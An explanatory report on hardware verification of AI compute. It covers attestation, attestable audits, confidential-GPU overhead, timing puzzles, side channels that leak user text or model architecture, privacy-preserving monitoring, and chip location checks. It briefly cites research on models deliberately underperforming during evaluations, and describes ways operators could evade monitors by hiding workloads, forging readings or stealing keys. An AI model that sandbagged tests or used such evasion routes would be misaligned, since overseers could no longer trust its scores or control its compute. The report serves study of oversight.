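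Attestation differs from secure boot, in which a chip starts only software that its manufacturer has signed. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that secure boot needs only a public key on the chip. An attacker who reads that key gains nothing, though the chip must prevent anyone from overwriting it. A chip that performs attestation must keep its private key secret, because anyone who obtained it could forge the chip's reports.

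The verifier also has to trust NVIDIA, which makes the chip, issues its certificates and publishes the reference hashes. Intel describes a setup with two independent verification services, its own and NVIDIA's, but the check on the GPU still depends on NVIDIA's hashes. A bank's regulator in a country that trusts NVIDIA may accept this, but a government that suspects the company of helping a rival would find it harder to accept.

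### From the chip to the model

The investigator of the refused loan wants to know which model ran, but a list of driver and firmware hashes does not include the model. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It can provide the missing information about the model.

The confidential computing hardware described earlier creates such an area on an AI server, using Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) for the main processor and NVIDIA's confidential mode for the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that the GPU releases the keys for a session only after the attestation checks succeed.

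A program inside the protected area can have the hardware sign extra data along with the usual measurements. An approved program can therefore hash the weights it has loaded and include the hash in the signed report. The verifier confirms that the hardware is genuine, then that the program is the approved one, and can then trust the hash.

As noted earlier, confidential mode also disables or restricts some of the GPU's monitoring, including activity tracing and fine-grained timers.

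### Proving that a model passed a test

Suppose a regulator wants proof that the bank's model has passed a safety test. The developer does not want to hand over the weights, and the auditor does not want to reveal the questions, in case the developer trains the model to answer them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for this situation:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and its questions.
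2. A protected area starts from a published software image. It creates a new pair of keys, and the hardware signs a statement that links the public key to that image.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the statement, then use the public key to send in their material. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Neither can read what the other sent.
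4. The test runs and produces one overall score. The hardware signs a record that contains the score and the hashes of the model and the test, and the protected area publishes it in a public log.
5. When someone later uses the model, a protected area checks that the weights match the hash in the log and refuses to run if they differ. The user receives the answer with a signed record that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

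If the bank had kept this last kind of record for the refusal, the loan investigator could confirm which model had received the customer's file and what it had answered, without relying on the bank's own log. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's operator who wants to prove in court that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed an audit. The procedure would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

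Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which cannot use a GPU. They ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on tests of general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations, with 500 prompts per test. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, so a 200-token answer would take almost two minutes. An ordinary GPU running the uncompressed model produced 202 tokens a second.

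They put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure matches their test on an ordinary processor without an enclave. Their prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU, give a ratio of about 48. Most of the extra cost comes from running the prototype without a GPU. They expect a version with a suitable GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference.

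The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on general knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could process. The procedure allows a developer to audit a compressed copy and deploy the original, with a signed record that the copy was made from the original. The audit score then applies only approximately to the model people use.

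Any change to the weights produces a new hash, so a developer who updates a model every week would need a new audit every week. Ruiloba Portilla lists this as an open problem, along with the need to run all inference inside protected hardware.

### How much it slows a GPU down

Confidential computing slows current GPUs by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third, depending on the software and its settings. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* compares runs with and without protection on the same eight-B200 server. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a single H100 rented from Google's cloud.

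| Work | Hardware | Loss of speed with protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, well configured | 4 B200s | About 1.5% |
| Inference, well configured | 8 B200s | About 3% |
| Inference, standard software settings | 1 B200 | 35–39% |
| Training | 8 B200s | 10–13% |
| Inference, Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 15% |
| Inference, Qwen3-30B | 1 H100 | 17% |

The H100 losses are calculated from the reported output, which fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second for Mistral-7B and from 994 to 820 for Qwen3-30B. Wang and colleagues give 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide by the slower speed. Their figures show how much extra capacity an operator would need to serve the same users, and they suggest reserving an additional 15 to 25 per cent. Users also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first token.

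The B200 study attributes the slowdown to communication, since protection doesn't slow the GPU's arithmetic. Each command from the host to run a kernel crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. With protection, a simulated step with 181 kernels took 2.4 times as long when the host sent each command separately, but only 4 per cent longer when it sent them all as one package. Encrypting the links between GPUs also takes time, which explains why training slowed and why eight GPUs lost more speed than four.

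These results suggest that good software can remove most of the slowdown in inference. However, the B200 study covers only one server and comes from Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from reporting a small slowdown. Wang and colleagues did not measure what caused the slowdown they found, so it is unclear whether the same software changes would help on the H100. Neither study tested whether the protection was secure, and the H100 ran with secure boot switched off.

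The slowdown matters because it gives operators a reason to leave protection off. A bank that handles private files could probably tolerate a few per cent. A developer might object more to losing 10 to 13 per cent on a training run that occupies thousands of GPUs for months.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Attestation proves that particular code was loaded on a particular chip, but not that the code or the model behaves well. The bank's model could refuse an applicant unfairly even if every signature were valid and every hash matched. The signed test score adds evidence about behaviour, but only on the questions in the test. Schnabl and colleagues also cite research on models that deliberately underperform during evaluations, and the signature on a score obtained that way would still be valid.

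A matching hash identifies a version of a program, but a verifier must examine the program to learn what it does. Schnabl and colleagues therefore publish their software image and the instructions for building it, so that anyone can read the code, build it and check that they get the same hash. Outsiders cannot do this with the closed parts of NVIDIA's software. They can confirm that a GPU is running an official driver, but they have to trust NVIDIA about what the closed parts do.

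Attestation also does not stop a bank from running an audited model on one server and sending difficult cases to another. The missing signatures would reveal this only if someone expected a signature with every answer.

Finally, the GPU's telemetry is not yet trustworthy. According to Monfared and colleagues, nothing guarantees an accurate account of how much the chip has been used, even in confidential mode. A verifier could learn that a GPU started with approved firmware and still have no signed record of how much power it drew afterward.

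### When the attacker owns the chip

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken protections of this kind. Monfared and colleagues note that NVIDIA explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from those its confidential mode is meant to withstand. That exclusion is reasonable for the product's main market. A hospital that rents a GPU mostly needs protection from other customers and from the cloud provider's staff, and the provider would risk its business by attacking its customers. But a government that wants to hide a training run owns the chips, can employ specialists and has years to work on them.

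Ruiloba Portilla, who reviewed whether existing security standards could support AI verification, likewise notes that commercial versions are not typically designed to resist such an attacker. Makers can fix a firmware flaw with an update, and verifiers can then reject reports from the old version, but makers cannot fix a flaw in the circuits of chips they have already sold.

One way to deter physical tampering is to make it easier to detect. Inspectors can visit the data centre, and seals or tamper-evident cameras can show whether anyone has opened a server between visits. Inspectors also have to check the cameras on site, because someone could tamper with them too.

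A verifier can also avoid relying on the chip alone by re-running a random sample of the work on separate trusted computers, as in the schemes described earlier, or by comparing the chip's reports with readings from network taps and a power probe. If two checks each miss a violation 20 per cent of the time and fail independently, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. But if both depend on the same secret key, an operator who extracts the key can defeat them both.

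Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which result to believe. This makes it harder to deceive anyone with a false score, but it weakens secrecy because the developer has to load the weights into every system, and a flaw in any one system could expose them.

### Timing the chip instead

Monfared and colleagues tried a method that doesn't require the verifier to trust the GPU or its host. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and measures how long the correct answer takes. A GPU busy with other work should answer late, and the operator cannot produce an early answer without doing the computation. They tested four kinds of puzzle on two NVIDIA GPUs, the older T4 and the H100.

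In the first, the GPU searches for a number whose hash falls below a target. It can only guess, so the average time depends on its speed:

average time = 1 / (R × p)

The average time to solve a puzzle is 1/(R × p) seconds, where R is the number of guesses per second and p is the chance that a guess succeeds. If one guess in 8,192 succeeds and an idle GPU makes 4,096 guesses a second, the average is 2 seconds. If other work takes up half of the GPU, the average rises to 4 seconds. The time for a single puzzle is weak evidence of how busy the chip is, because a lucky guess can come early even on a busy chip. Monfared and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the times of at least 20 puzzles.

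The second puzzle doesn't depend on luck, so the time it takes is much more predictable. The GPU squares a large number, keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, and repeats this with the result a set number of times. Each step needs the previous result, so multiple processors can't run the steps in parallel. The GPU can also supply a short proof that lets the verifier check the answer without repeating every step.

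The third uses the matrix circuits that do most of the work in AI. The GPU multiplies two matrices, A and B, to get C. In the H100 tests, each matrix had 32,768 rows and columns. The verifier does not have to repeat the multiplication. It picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, and checks whether:

A × (B × r) = C × r

A wrong answer passes this check at most half the time, so it passes five checks at most once in 32 tries. Five checks take about 1/2,000 of the arithmetic of the full multiplication. Chips round their results, so the verifier has to accept small differences or use whole-number arithmetic.

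The fourth puzzle tests memory instead of processors. The verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with random data and, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the fetch delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which made the move easy to detect. Running Qwen2.5-72B on the same GPU pushed some of the data out of memory and noticeably delayed the answer.

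| Puzzle | What it tests | Time to detect other work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Ordinary processors and memory | Long, needs many answers | High power use |
| Repeated squaring | Ordinary processors | Medium | Continuous computing |
| Matrix multiplication | Matrix circuits | Long, needs many answers | High power use |
| Random data in memory | Memory | Short | Most of the GPU's memory |

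The first three puzzles have to run continuously, so they noticeably slow the GPU's normal work. The memory test ran at random intervals of up to two minutes and used hardly any extra power. But it fills 60 gigabytes of memory, which leaves only about 20 free on an 80-gigabyte H100. An honest operator could not serve a large model alongside the test. A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes, so a dishonest operator could still fit one in the remaining space.

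A late answer shows that something else is using the GPU, but not whether it is a training run, a chatbot or a video game. Response times rose with the size of the language model running alongside the puzzle, which suggests they could also indicate roughly how busy the chip is. Rahman and Tajdari regard the two approaches as complementary because their classifier can identify training but needs unforged readings.

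The operator could also pass the puzzle to another machine. To prevent this, Monfared and colleagues propose adding a calculation whose rounding errors are characteristic of one GPU model. These errors do not distinguish two GPUs of the same model, so an idle H100 in the next rack might solve the puzzle in place of a busy one. Monfared and colleagues consider this acceptable, but it would be a serious gap for a verifier who wants to know what each chip is doing. The verifier could challenge every declared GPU at once so that none is free to help another, but the operator could still use any undeclared chips it had.

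Monfared and colleagues present the timings as indications rather than cryptographic proof. They set no threshold for a suspicious delay and report no rates of false alarms or missed cases. The method seems best suited to chips that an operator has declared idle, because the puzzles wouldn't slow down legitimate work and any late answer would be a reason to inspect.

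## What do hardware measurements give away about users and developers?

Very detailed hardware measurements can reveal most of a user's text, and less detailed ones can still reveal the design of a developer's model. A GPU's built-in readings, taken once a second, reveal far less, but the main argument that they are harmless is that they contain so little data. Several protections let an overseer check a system without reading its users' conversations, but each one limits what the overseer can find out.

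### Users' text

A mixture-of-experts model chooses a few of its sub-networks, or experts, for each token. A record of these choices contains no text, weights or activations, but Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered most of the text from such records in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*.

The experiment used gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model that has 24 layers and picks 4 of 32 experts for each token in each layer. A second network learned to reconstruct text from the model's expert choices on 100 million tokens of web text, cut into passages of 32 tokens. On 10 million new tokens, it identified 91.2 per cent correctly, or about three errors per passage. A simpler network that looked at one token at a time identified only 63.1 per cent correctly, or about twelve errors per passage. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from neighbouring words, which limit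 what a word can be.

A short calculation shows why the text survives. The number of ways to choose 4 experts from 32 is:

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960

An observer who learns which of these choices the model made in one layer gains at most log₂ 35,960, or 15.1 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question with equally likely answers. Identifying one token in gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary of 201,088 takes 17.6 bits. That is slightly more than one layer can reveal, but the model's 24 layers together can reveal up to 363 bits per token.

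The true amount is lower because the model uses some combinations more than others. Nuriyev and Kulp account for this and put the limit at 206 bits. The layers also repeat some of each other's information. But an observer needs only a small part of the total to identify a token.

They also replaced some of the recorded experts with random ones, to imitate a faulty measurement or a deliberate defence. This lowered the accuracy but did not stop the leak. They recommend protecting expert choices as carefully as the text itself.

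The test favoured the attacker, because the researchers took the expert choices for all 24 layers directly from the model instead of measuring them on a chip. They did not test whether the method transfers to a different model, or study systematically how well it handles longer passages. However, they cite Ding and colleagues, who inferred expert choices from a GPU's performance counters. If a data centre places experts on different GPUs, a record of which GPU was active at each moment might also be enough. A verifier who collected such a record to check the operator's declarations could end up holding users' conversations.

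A small model run at home can also leak what it writes. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, measured the electromagnetic emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while a Llama model with about 1 billion weights generated sensitive words such as "cancer" and "HIV" on it. From these emissions, their classifier identified the generated word from a set of 50 with 97.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 2 per cent for guessing.

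Another of their methods estimated the model's final activations and used them to rank all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. For words the method had not been trained on, it ranked the correct token among the top 100 in 67 per cent of cases. The researchers also used the estimated activations to reconstruct the general meaning of users' prompts.

The researchers worked under favourable conditions. In the main experiment, the prompt always had the same form and the sensitive word was always the second one in the reply. They fixed the processor's speed, placed the probe directly under the chip and took about 11 million samples of the final step in producing each word. A GPU that serves many people at once would be much harder to attack.

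### Developers' designs

A developer may want to protect a model's weights, training data and architecture (the number, types and sizes of its layers). The architecture is the easiest of these to infer because it determines which programs the GPU runs and how long they take.

Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *InferNet*, identified a model's architecture from a profiler's summary of ten runs. The summary gave totals and averages for each GPU program but not the order in which the programs ran. The best classifiers chose the correct architecture from 90 candidates every time, and three of the profiler's measurements were enough for nearly perfect results. Removing half of each model's capacity to make it run faster did not help hide its architecture.

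The method was less accurate when the attacker's training data came from a different GPU, with the best classifier scoring between 71 and 75 per cent. The method can only recognise architectures on its list, so it would misidentify a completely new design as one of those. The attacker also needs access to a profiler on the victim's machine, which newer NVIDIA tools can restrict to administrators.

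An attacker with an antenna can work out a model's architecture without access to the machine. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) picked up radio emissions from five high-end consumer GPUs from up to 6 metres away, and their method also worked through walls. The strength of the emissions changes with the GPU's memory traffic, which rises and falls as the model moves from one layer to the next. The researchers identified the number and types of layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy and settings such as layer size with 94.0 per cent accuracy. Unlike InferNet, their method can reconstruct previously unseen architectures. But a consumer card in an office computer is easier to single out than one of thousands of GPUs in a data centre.

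Someone who knows the architecture can build a similar model and practise attacks on it. Xiao and colleagues give the example of stickers on a road sign that make a self-driving car misread it. In the bank's case, the architecture might reveal which openly available model the bank had adapted. A fraudster could then download the original and test which loan applications it favoured.

The bank would still have its changes to the weights, but researchers are studying how to extract those too. *Kraken* (2026) considers an attacker who already knows the base model and tries to recover the developer's additions by measuring the GPU's emissions from a distance. Losing the additions would be more serious, because they are what the developer paid to train.

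### Is slow telemetry "content-agnostic"?

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari present a training detector that uses nine readings and never accesses a model's weights, data or settings. They therefore describe the readings as "content-agnostic" and privacy-preserving, but a user or developer will also care about what someone could infer from the readings.

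The best support for the claim is how little data the readings contain. Nine 4-byte readings a second contain at most 288 bits. A model like gpt-oss-20b that writes a token every 5 milliseconds for a single user produces 200 tokens a second, which take about 3,500 bits to store. Text is partly predictable and could be compressed, but the readings also contain much less than 288 bits of information because temperature and clock speed barely change from one second to the next. On a busy server the gap is far wider, as calculated earlier, so whole conversations cannot be recovered.

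Small leaks are still possible, since the answer to a yes/no question takes only one bit. Suppose the bank has its own GPU and handles one application at a time. An approval takes 200 tokens, while a refusal with reasons takes 800. At 5 milliseconds per token, the GPU is busy for one second for an approval and four for a refusal, so readings taken once a second would usually distinguish them. Anyone who also had the bank's appointment list could work out who had been refused. On a server with hundreds of simultaneous users, the other requests would hide the difference.

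There is also some evidence that the measurements leak information about developers. In one test, Anwar and colleagues gave the classifiers only clock speeds, temperature and power, all among the nine readings. The best classifier picked the right architecture from 60 candidates 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 per cent for guessing. But it had scored 100 per cent on its training data, and the researchers suspect that it partly learned accidental features of the test conditions. The real leak may therefore be smaller, though probably not zero.

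Rahman and Tajdari base their privacy argument on the kind of data the monitor reads and do not describe any attempt to extract private information from it. Researchers could test whether the readings reveal such information by running the same model on pairs of prompts that differ in topic, length or outcome, and checking whether a classifier can tell them apart from the readings. They would need to repeat this with different numbers of users, since one person's activity is easiest to see on an otherwise idle GPU. Slow telemetry is clearly more private than a profiler or a network tap, but the evidence does not establish that it is "content-agnostic".

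### Why finer signals expose more

The table orders the results by how detailed the inferred information is. The accuracies are not comparable, because choosing between two kinds of work is much easier than choosing one of 201,088 tokens.

| Signal | What researchers inferred | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built-in readings, once a second | Whether a GPU is training a model | 98.2% |
| Clock speeds, temperature and power | Which of 60 architectures | 61.3% |
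| Totals for each GPU program | Which of 90 architectures | 100% |
| Radio emissions from up to 6 metres | Number and types of layers | 97.6% |
| Emissions measured next to a small processor | Which of 50 words the model wrote | 97.2% |
| Expert choices in all 24 layers | Each token of a 32-token passage | 91.2% |

A signal detailed enough to explain a model's behaviour is also detailed enough to expose private content. For example, if a model advises against giving a customer a loan because of an old debt, everyone who reads the explanation learns about the debt. Better engineering cannot avoid this, because an explanation that left out the customer's circumstances would be of no use to her.

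Measurements can reveal a user's data without explaining the model's decision. Someone who reconstructs text from a mixture-of-experts model's expert choices has the customer's file but still does not know why the model refused her. As measurements become more detailed, they can therefore expose private data well before they explain the model's decisions.

Activations may reveal even more than the text does. In the experiment on Claude described earlier, the researchers found "spider" in the model's activations although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. A model that processes a loan file might also represent a guess that the applicant is ill or pregnant. A full recording of the activations would preserve that guess even if nobody had written it down.

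The practical question is therefore who can see the detailed data, which already exists inside the machine. The following protections are meant to let an outsider learn something from the data without receiving a copy.

### Releasing only a verdict

One option is to analyse the data where it is and release only the result. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, want AI chips to include the kind of added processor proposed for FlexHEG. This processor could confirm that a model had passed a safety test without revealing anything else. The sealed room with three computers described earlier works on the same principle.

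A yes/no verdict reveals at most one bit, but eighteen well-chosen questions can distinguish 2¹⁸ (262,144) possibilities, enough to identify any token in gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary. A verifier who could ask unlimited questions about the customer's file could eventually reconstruct it, so the parties have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often the verifier can ask them.

The main drawback is that an outsider cannot easily check a verdict. For example, an inspector has to look at the program to tell the training detector's real flags from its false ones, and a verifier who receives only the word "fail" cannot see the program. The parties could agree to release more detail after a failed check, but honest operators would then lose some privacy with every false alarm.

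### Proving that a filter ran

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) develops the idea that an overseer may not need to know anything about individual conversations if it can confirm that each one went through the required checks. The essay came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but gives the author's own views.

The operator would run its model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor. The software there would check that the user is allowed to use the model, pass the prompt and answer through safety filters, and write a summary to a tamper-evident log. The auditor would read the source code and use attestation to confirm that the same code was running. If a filter flagged a conversation, a second protected system could decide what to do, so no employee would need to read it.

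Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs for AI services in which a user's device runs a similar check before sending any data. Gloria Z argues that auditors could build on these products, since the companies already have a commercial reason to make them work. The public could use the same method to check that a government is not misusing AI for surveillance.

Attestation covers only what the hardware measures when the software starts. An audit of WhatsApp's design by the security firm Trail of Bits, cited in the essay, emphasised this weakness. If the measurement leaves out a setting that switches off the filter, an operator could change that setting and the signature would still be valid. Even a filter that runs exactly as promised can miss harmful requests or flag innocent ones.

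The operator could also start a second copy of the model without filters on the same machine, and attestation of the first copy would not reveal it. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs secretly uses 1 per cent of its computing power. If each GPU performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the hidden share reaches 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict limit in the institute's proposed treaty on AI training, in under four months.

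An auditor could look for the hidden work by comparing the declared work with the chips' performance counters. But according to the essay, attackers have used such counters to extract secrets from protected areas, so using them for oversight could compromise privacy. Power and network measurements might be safer, though the author is unsure how much detail they could provide. But the timing and volume of network traffic can identify users even when its content is encrypted.

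### Adding up encrypted readings

Some organisations need statistics about many GPUs and have no interest in any particular one. Chip designers, for example, want to know how customers use their products, but customers do not want to reveal what they run. McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Penrose*, designed a system for this:

1. Each participating GPU measures one in every 10,000 of the programs it runs and collects the results in a histogram.
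2. The user's computer encrypts the histogram with the chip designer's public key and sends it through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address.
3. A separate organisation's server adds up the encrypted histograms for each application. It has no key to read them.
4. The chip designer receives the encrypted totals and decrypts them.

The server can add numbers that it cannot read because of a method called Paillier encryption. To encrypt a count c, the computer picks a random number r and calculates:

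Enc(c) = g<sup>c</sup> × r<sup>n</sup> mod n²

Here n and g are public, and "mod n²" means the remainder after division by n². Multiplying two encrypted counts gives g<sup>c₁</sup> × g<sup>c₂</sup> = g<sup>c₁ + c₂</sup>, so the product encrypts the sum of the counts.

Suppose n is 15, g is 16, and two GPUs have the counts 3 and 4 to report. With the random numbers 2 and 7, the encrypted counts are 53 and 223. The server multiplies them to get 11,819 and divides by 225, which leaves a remainder of 119. The chip designer decrypts 119 and gets the total, 7, without learning the individual counts. Anyone could break this example by factoring 15 into 3 × 5, but in Penrose n has about 617 digits.

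In tests on A100 GPUs, the system slowed 154 applications by an average of 0.045 per cent, although some short ones slowed by up to 7 per cent. McDougall and colleagues then simulated 100,000 GPUs running 2,000 applications and found that the system would gather nearly complete statistics within about a day. One server could handle all the GPUs for around $5,500 a year.

The privacy guarantee assumes that the server and the chip designer follow the rules and do not work together. If the server passed on individual histograms, the designer could decrypt each one, though Tor should still hide whose it was. Rare applications are also a problem, because if only one company runs a program, the total for that program is just that company's data. Adding random noise to the results would help, but the researchers rejected this because it made the measurements too inaccurate.

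Penrose would be of little use for enforcing rules, because a total from 100,000 GPUs does not show which one is secretly training a model, and participants can submit false data. It works well for chip designers because they do not need to hold anyone responsible.

### Keeping less data for less time

Data-protection law also limits what organisations may record. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. It requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Once that purpose no longer requires data that identifies people, organisations may not keep it in that form.

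Technical logs can count as personal data under the GDPR. Researchers have reconstructed text from the expert choices of a mixture-of-experts model, so a bank that stored those choices next to a customer's account number would probably have to treat them as personal data. Power readings from a GPU shared by hundreds of people would be much harder to link to any one person. The GDPR does not protect a developer's model architecture or weights, so companies have to rely on contracts and trade-secret law for those.

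For the refused loan, the bank has a good reason to keep whatever an investigator would need to rerun the model until the customer can no longer bring a complaint or a legal claim. It would struggle to justify storing every customer's activations as well. The GDPR sets no fixed general retention period, so the bank has to choose one and be able to defend it. If it deletes the records too early, the customer loses evidence she needs, but keeping everything creates a large store of private data that someone could steal.

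Deletion also complicates tamper-evident logs. The bank can delete a record and keep its hash, so the chain stays intact. But if the record contained only an income and a decision, someone could recover it by hashing every possibility until one matched. With incomes in whole pounds up to £200,000 and two possible decisions, there are only about 400,000 combinations, which a laptop could try in less than a second. To prevent this, the bank can add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and delete that number along with the record.

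### Does hardware remove the conflict?

Ammann and Dalrymple claim that governments must now choose between forgoing oversight and intruding on privacy, and that hardware-based verification would "break this deadlock". They compare it to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far their cars had travelled. They estimate that a three-year programme costing about $30 million could develop the technology far enough for industry to take over.

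The claim is convincing for narrow questions that the parties can agree on in advance, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit or whether a model achieved a certain score on a test. The answers are short and contain no information about any user. The odometer is a good comparison because it shows a single number.

Many questions about AI can be answered only if a person sees some of the content. A loan customer wants reasons for a decision, and those have to include private details. An investigator who suspects that an AI agent deceived its users will need to read what it wrote. Nobody can write a program in advance to judge a kind of harm that nobody has foreseen. The useful safeguards in these cases are legal ones, such as a court order or the customer's consent.

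Ammann and Dalrymple also want the added processor to be flexible and updatable, so that it can enforce new rules as AI changes. Because it would sit in the path of the chip's data, an update could turn a device that checks the size of training runs into one that searches conversations for forbidden opinions. They would address this risk by developing the design in the open, so that independent experts can look for back doors. That would help people trust the original device, but people would also need a say over every later update. Requiring several parties to approve each update would make abuse harder, but it would also slow repairs when someone finds a security flaw.

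## Who collects hardware data today, and under what rules?

The companies that run AI chips collect most of the hardware data, for their own purposes and under contracts rather than laws. A US bill close to passing would require some reporting on where chips are. The European Union's logging rule, which will not apply until December 2027, covers what AI systems do but does not require a record made in hardware.

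Cloud providers already record which accelerators a customer rents, for how long, and how much power and bandwidth they use. Providers need these records for billing and fraud detection, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But each provider sees only its own machines. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have split the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, into 58 jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> each. If the developer had spread those jobs over several providers, none of them would have seen the whole run.

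### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, appears to be the largest known scheme that gathers readings from many owners' chips. NVIDIA made it generally available in May 2026, free of charge (NVIDIA, 2026). Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages, and customers monitor their chips on a website.

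According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent describes each machine once, and again whenever something changes. The description includes the serial number of every GPU, the driver and firmware versions, and the server's public internet address. The agent also takes repeated readings, such as clock speeds, memory in use, memory errors and slowdowns caused by heat. NVIDIA's notes on the program's source code also list power draw, temperature and utilisation.

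The readings from NVIDIA's service include most of the nine that Rahman and Tajdari used to tell training from inference. NVIDIA presents the service as a way to find failing or idle chips, but someone with access to the data could also try to classify what the chips are running, if the readings are frequent enough.

The agent cannot change a server's settings, and NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it sends. Once a day, the service uses attestation to check that each GPU is genuine and has the expected firmware. This check works on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper chips such as the H100. Attestation does not cover the power and memory readings, which a dishonest customer might still be able to falsify.

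Reports differ on what NVIDIA itself learns. NVIDIA says the tool sends telemetry to NVIDIA's cloud service, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes the news site TechCrunch as saying that the tool "does not provide data directly to Nvidia". Both could be true if NVIDIA stores the data but has agreed not to look at each customer's records. The customer's privacy would then depend on that agreement rather than on the technology.

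The service was voluntary at first. In November 2026, NVIDIA reportedly began to require it of cloud companies in South-East Asia seeking official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require some neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use the service to show which chips they have, and where, when the US Commerce Department audits them. NVIDIA says the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

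That is a large number for a monitoring scheme but a small share of the chips in use. By the estimate cited earlier, 100,000 is about 2.5 per cent of the nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs NVIDIA shipped in 2023 alone. NVIDIA also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

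A smuggler will not install the agent, so the service cannot find a stolen chip directly, but it could help an inspector notice that chips are missing. Suppose NVIDIA's sales records show that 1,000 GPUs went to a provider in Malaysia, but only 700 of their serial numbers appear in the service. The inspector can then ask to see the other 300. Such checks are needed. Servers with Blackwell chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and their Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia.

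### Finding a chip by signal delay

A server's internet address gives a rough location, but an operator can disguise it by sending traffic through a computer in another country. The time a signal takes to reach the chip and return is harder to fake. According to TRT World, an NVIDIA official said in December 2025 that the company's new software would estimate location from this delay, using servers that NVIDIA runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that NVIDIA has not said exactly how it will verify locations in audits.

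A check based on signal delay has three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the whole trip took t milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometres is:

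d = 200 × t / 2

Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

Cables rarely run in straight lines and signing the reply takes time, so the true distance is usually well below the limit. Congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur took 40 milliseconds to reply, the test could not rule out Shanghai, so the landmark should repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. Using several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

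An operator could place the chip somewhat farther away by using radio links, which carry signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. This raises the limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 kilometres, which still excludes Shanghai. Stealing the chip's key would be a more serious attack, because any computer near the landmark could then answer in the chip's place.

The method is cheap, though cost estimates vary. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for several dozen landmarks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is small compared with the value of smuggled chips. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation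 that found $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips had reached China in three months.

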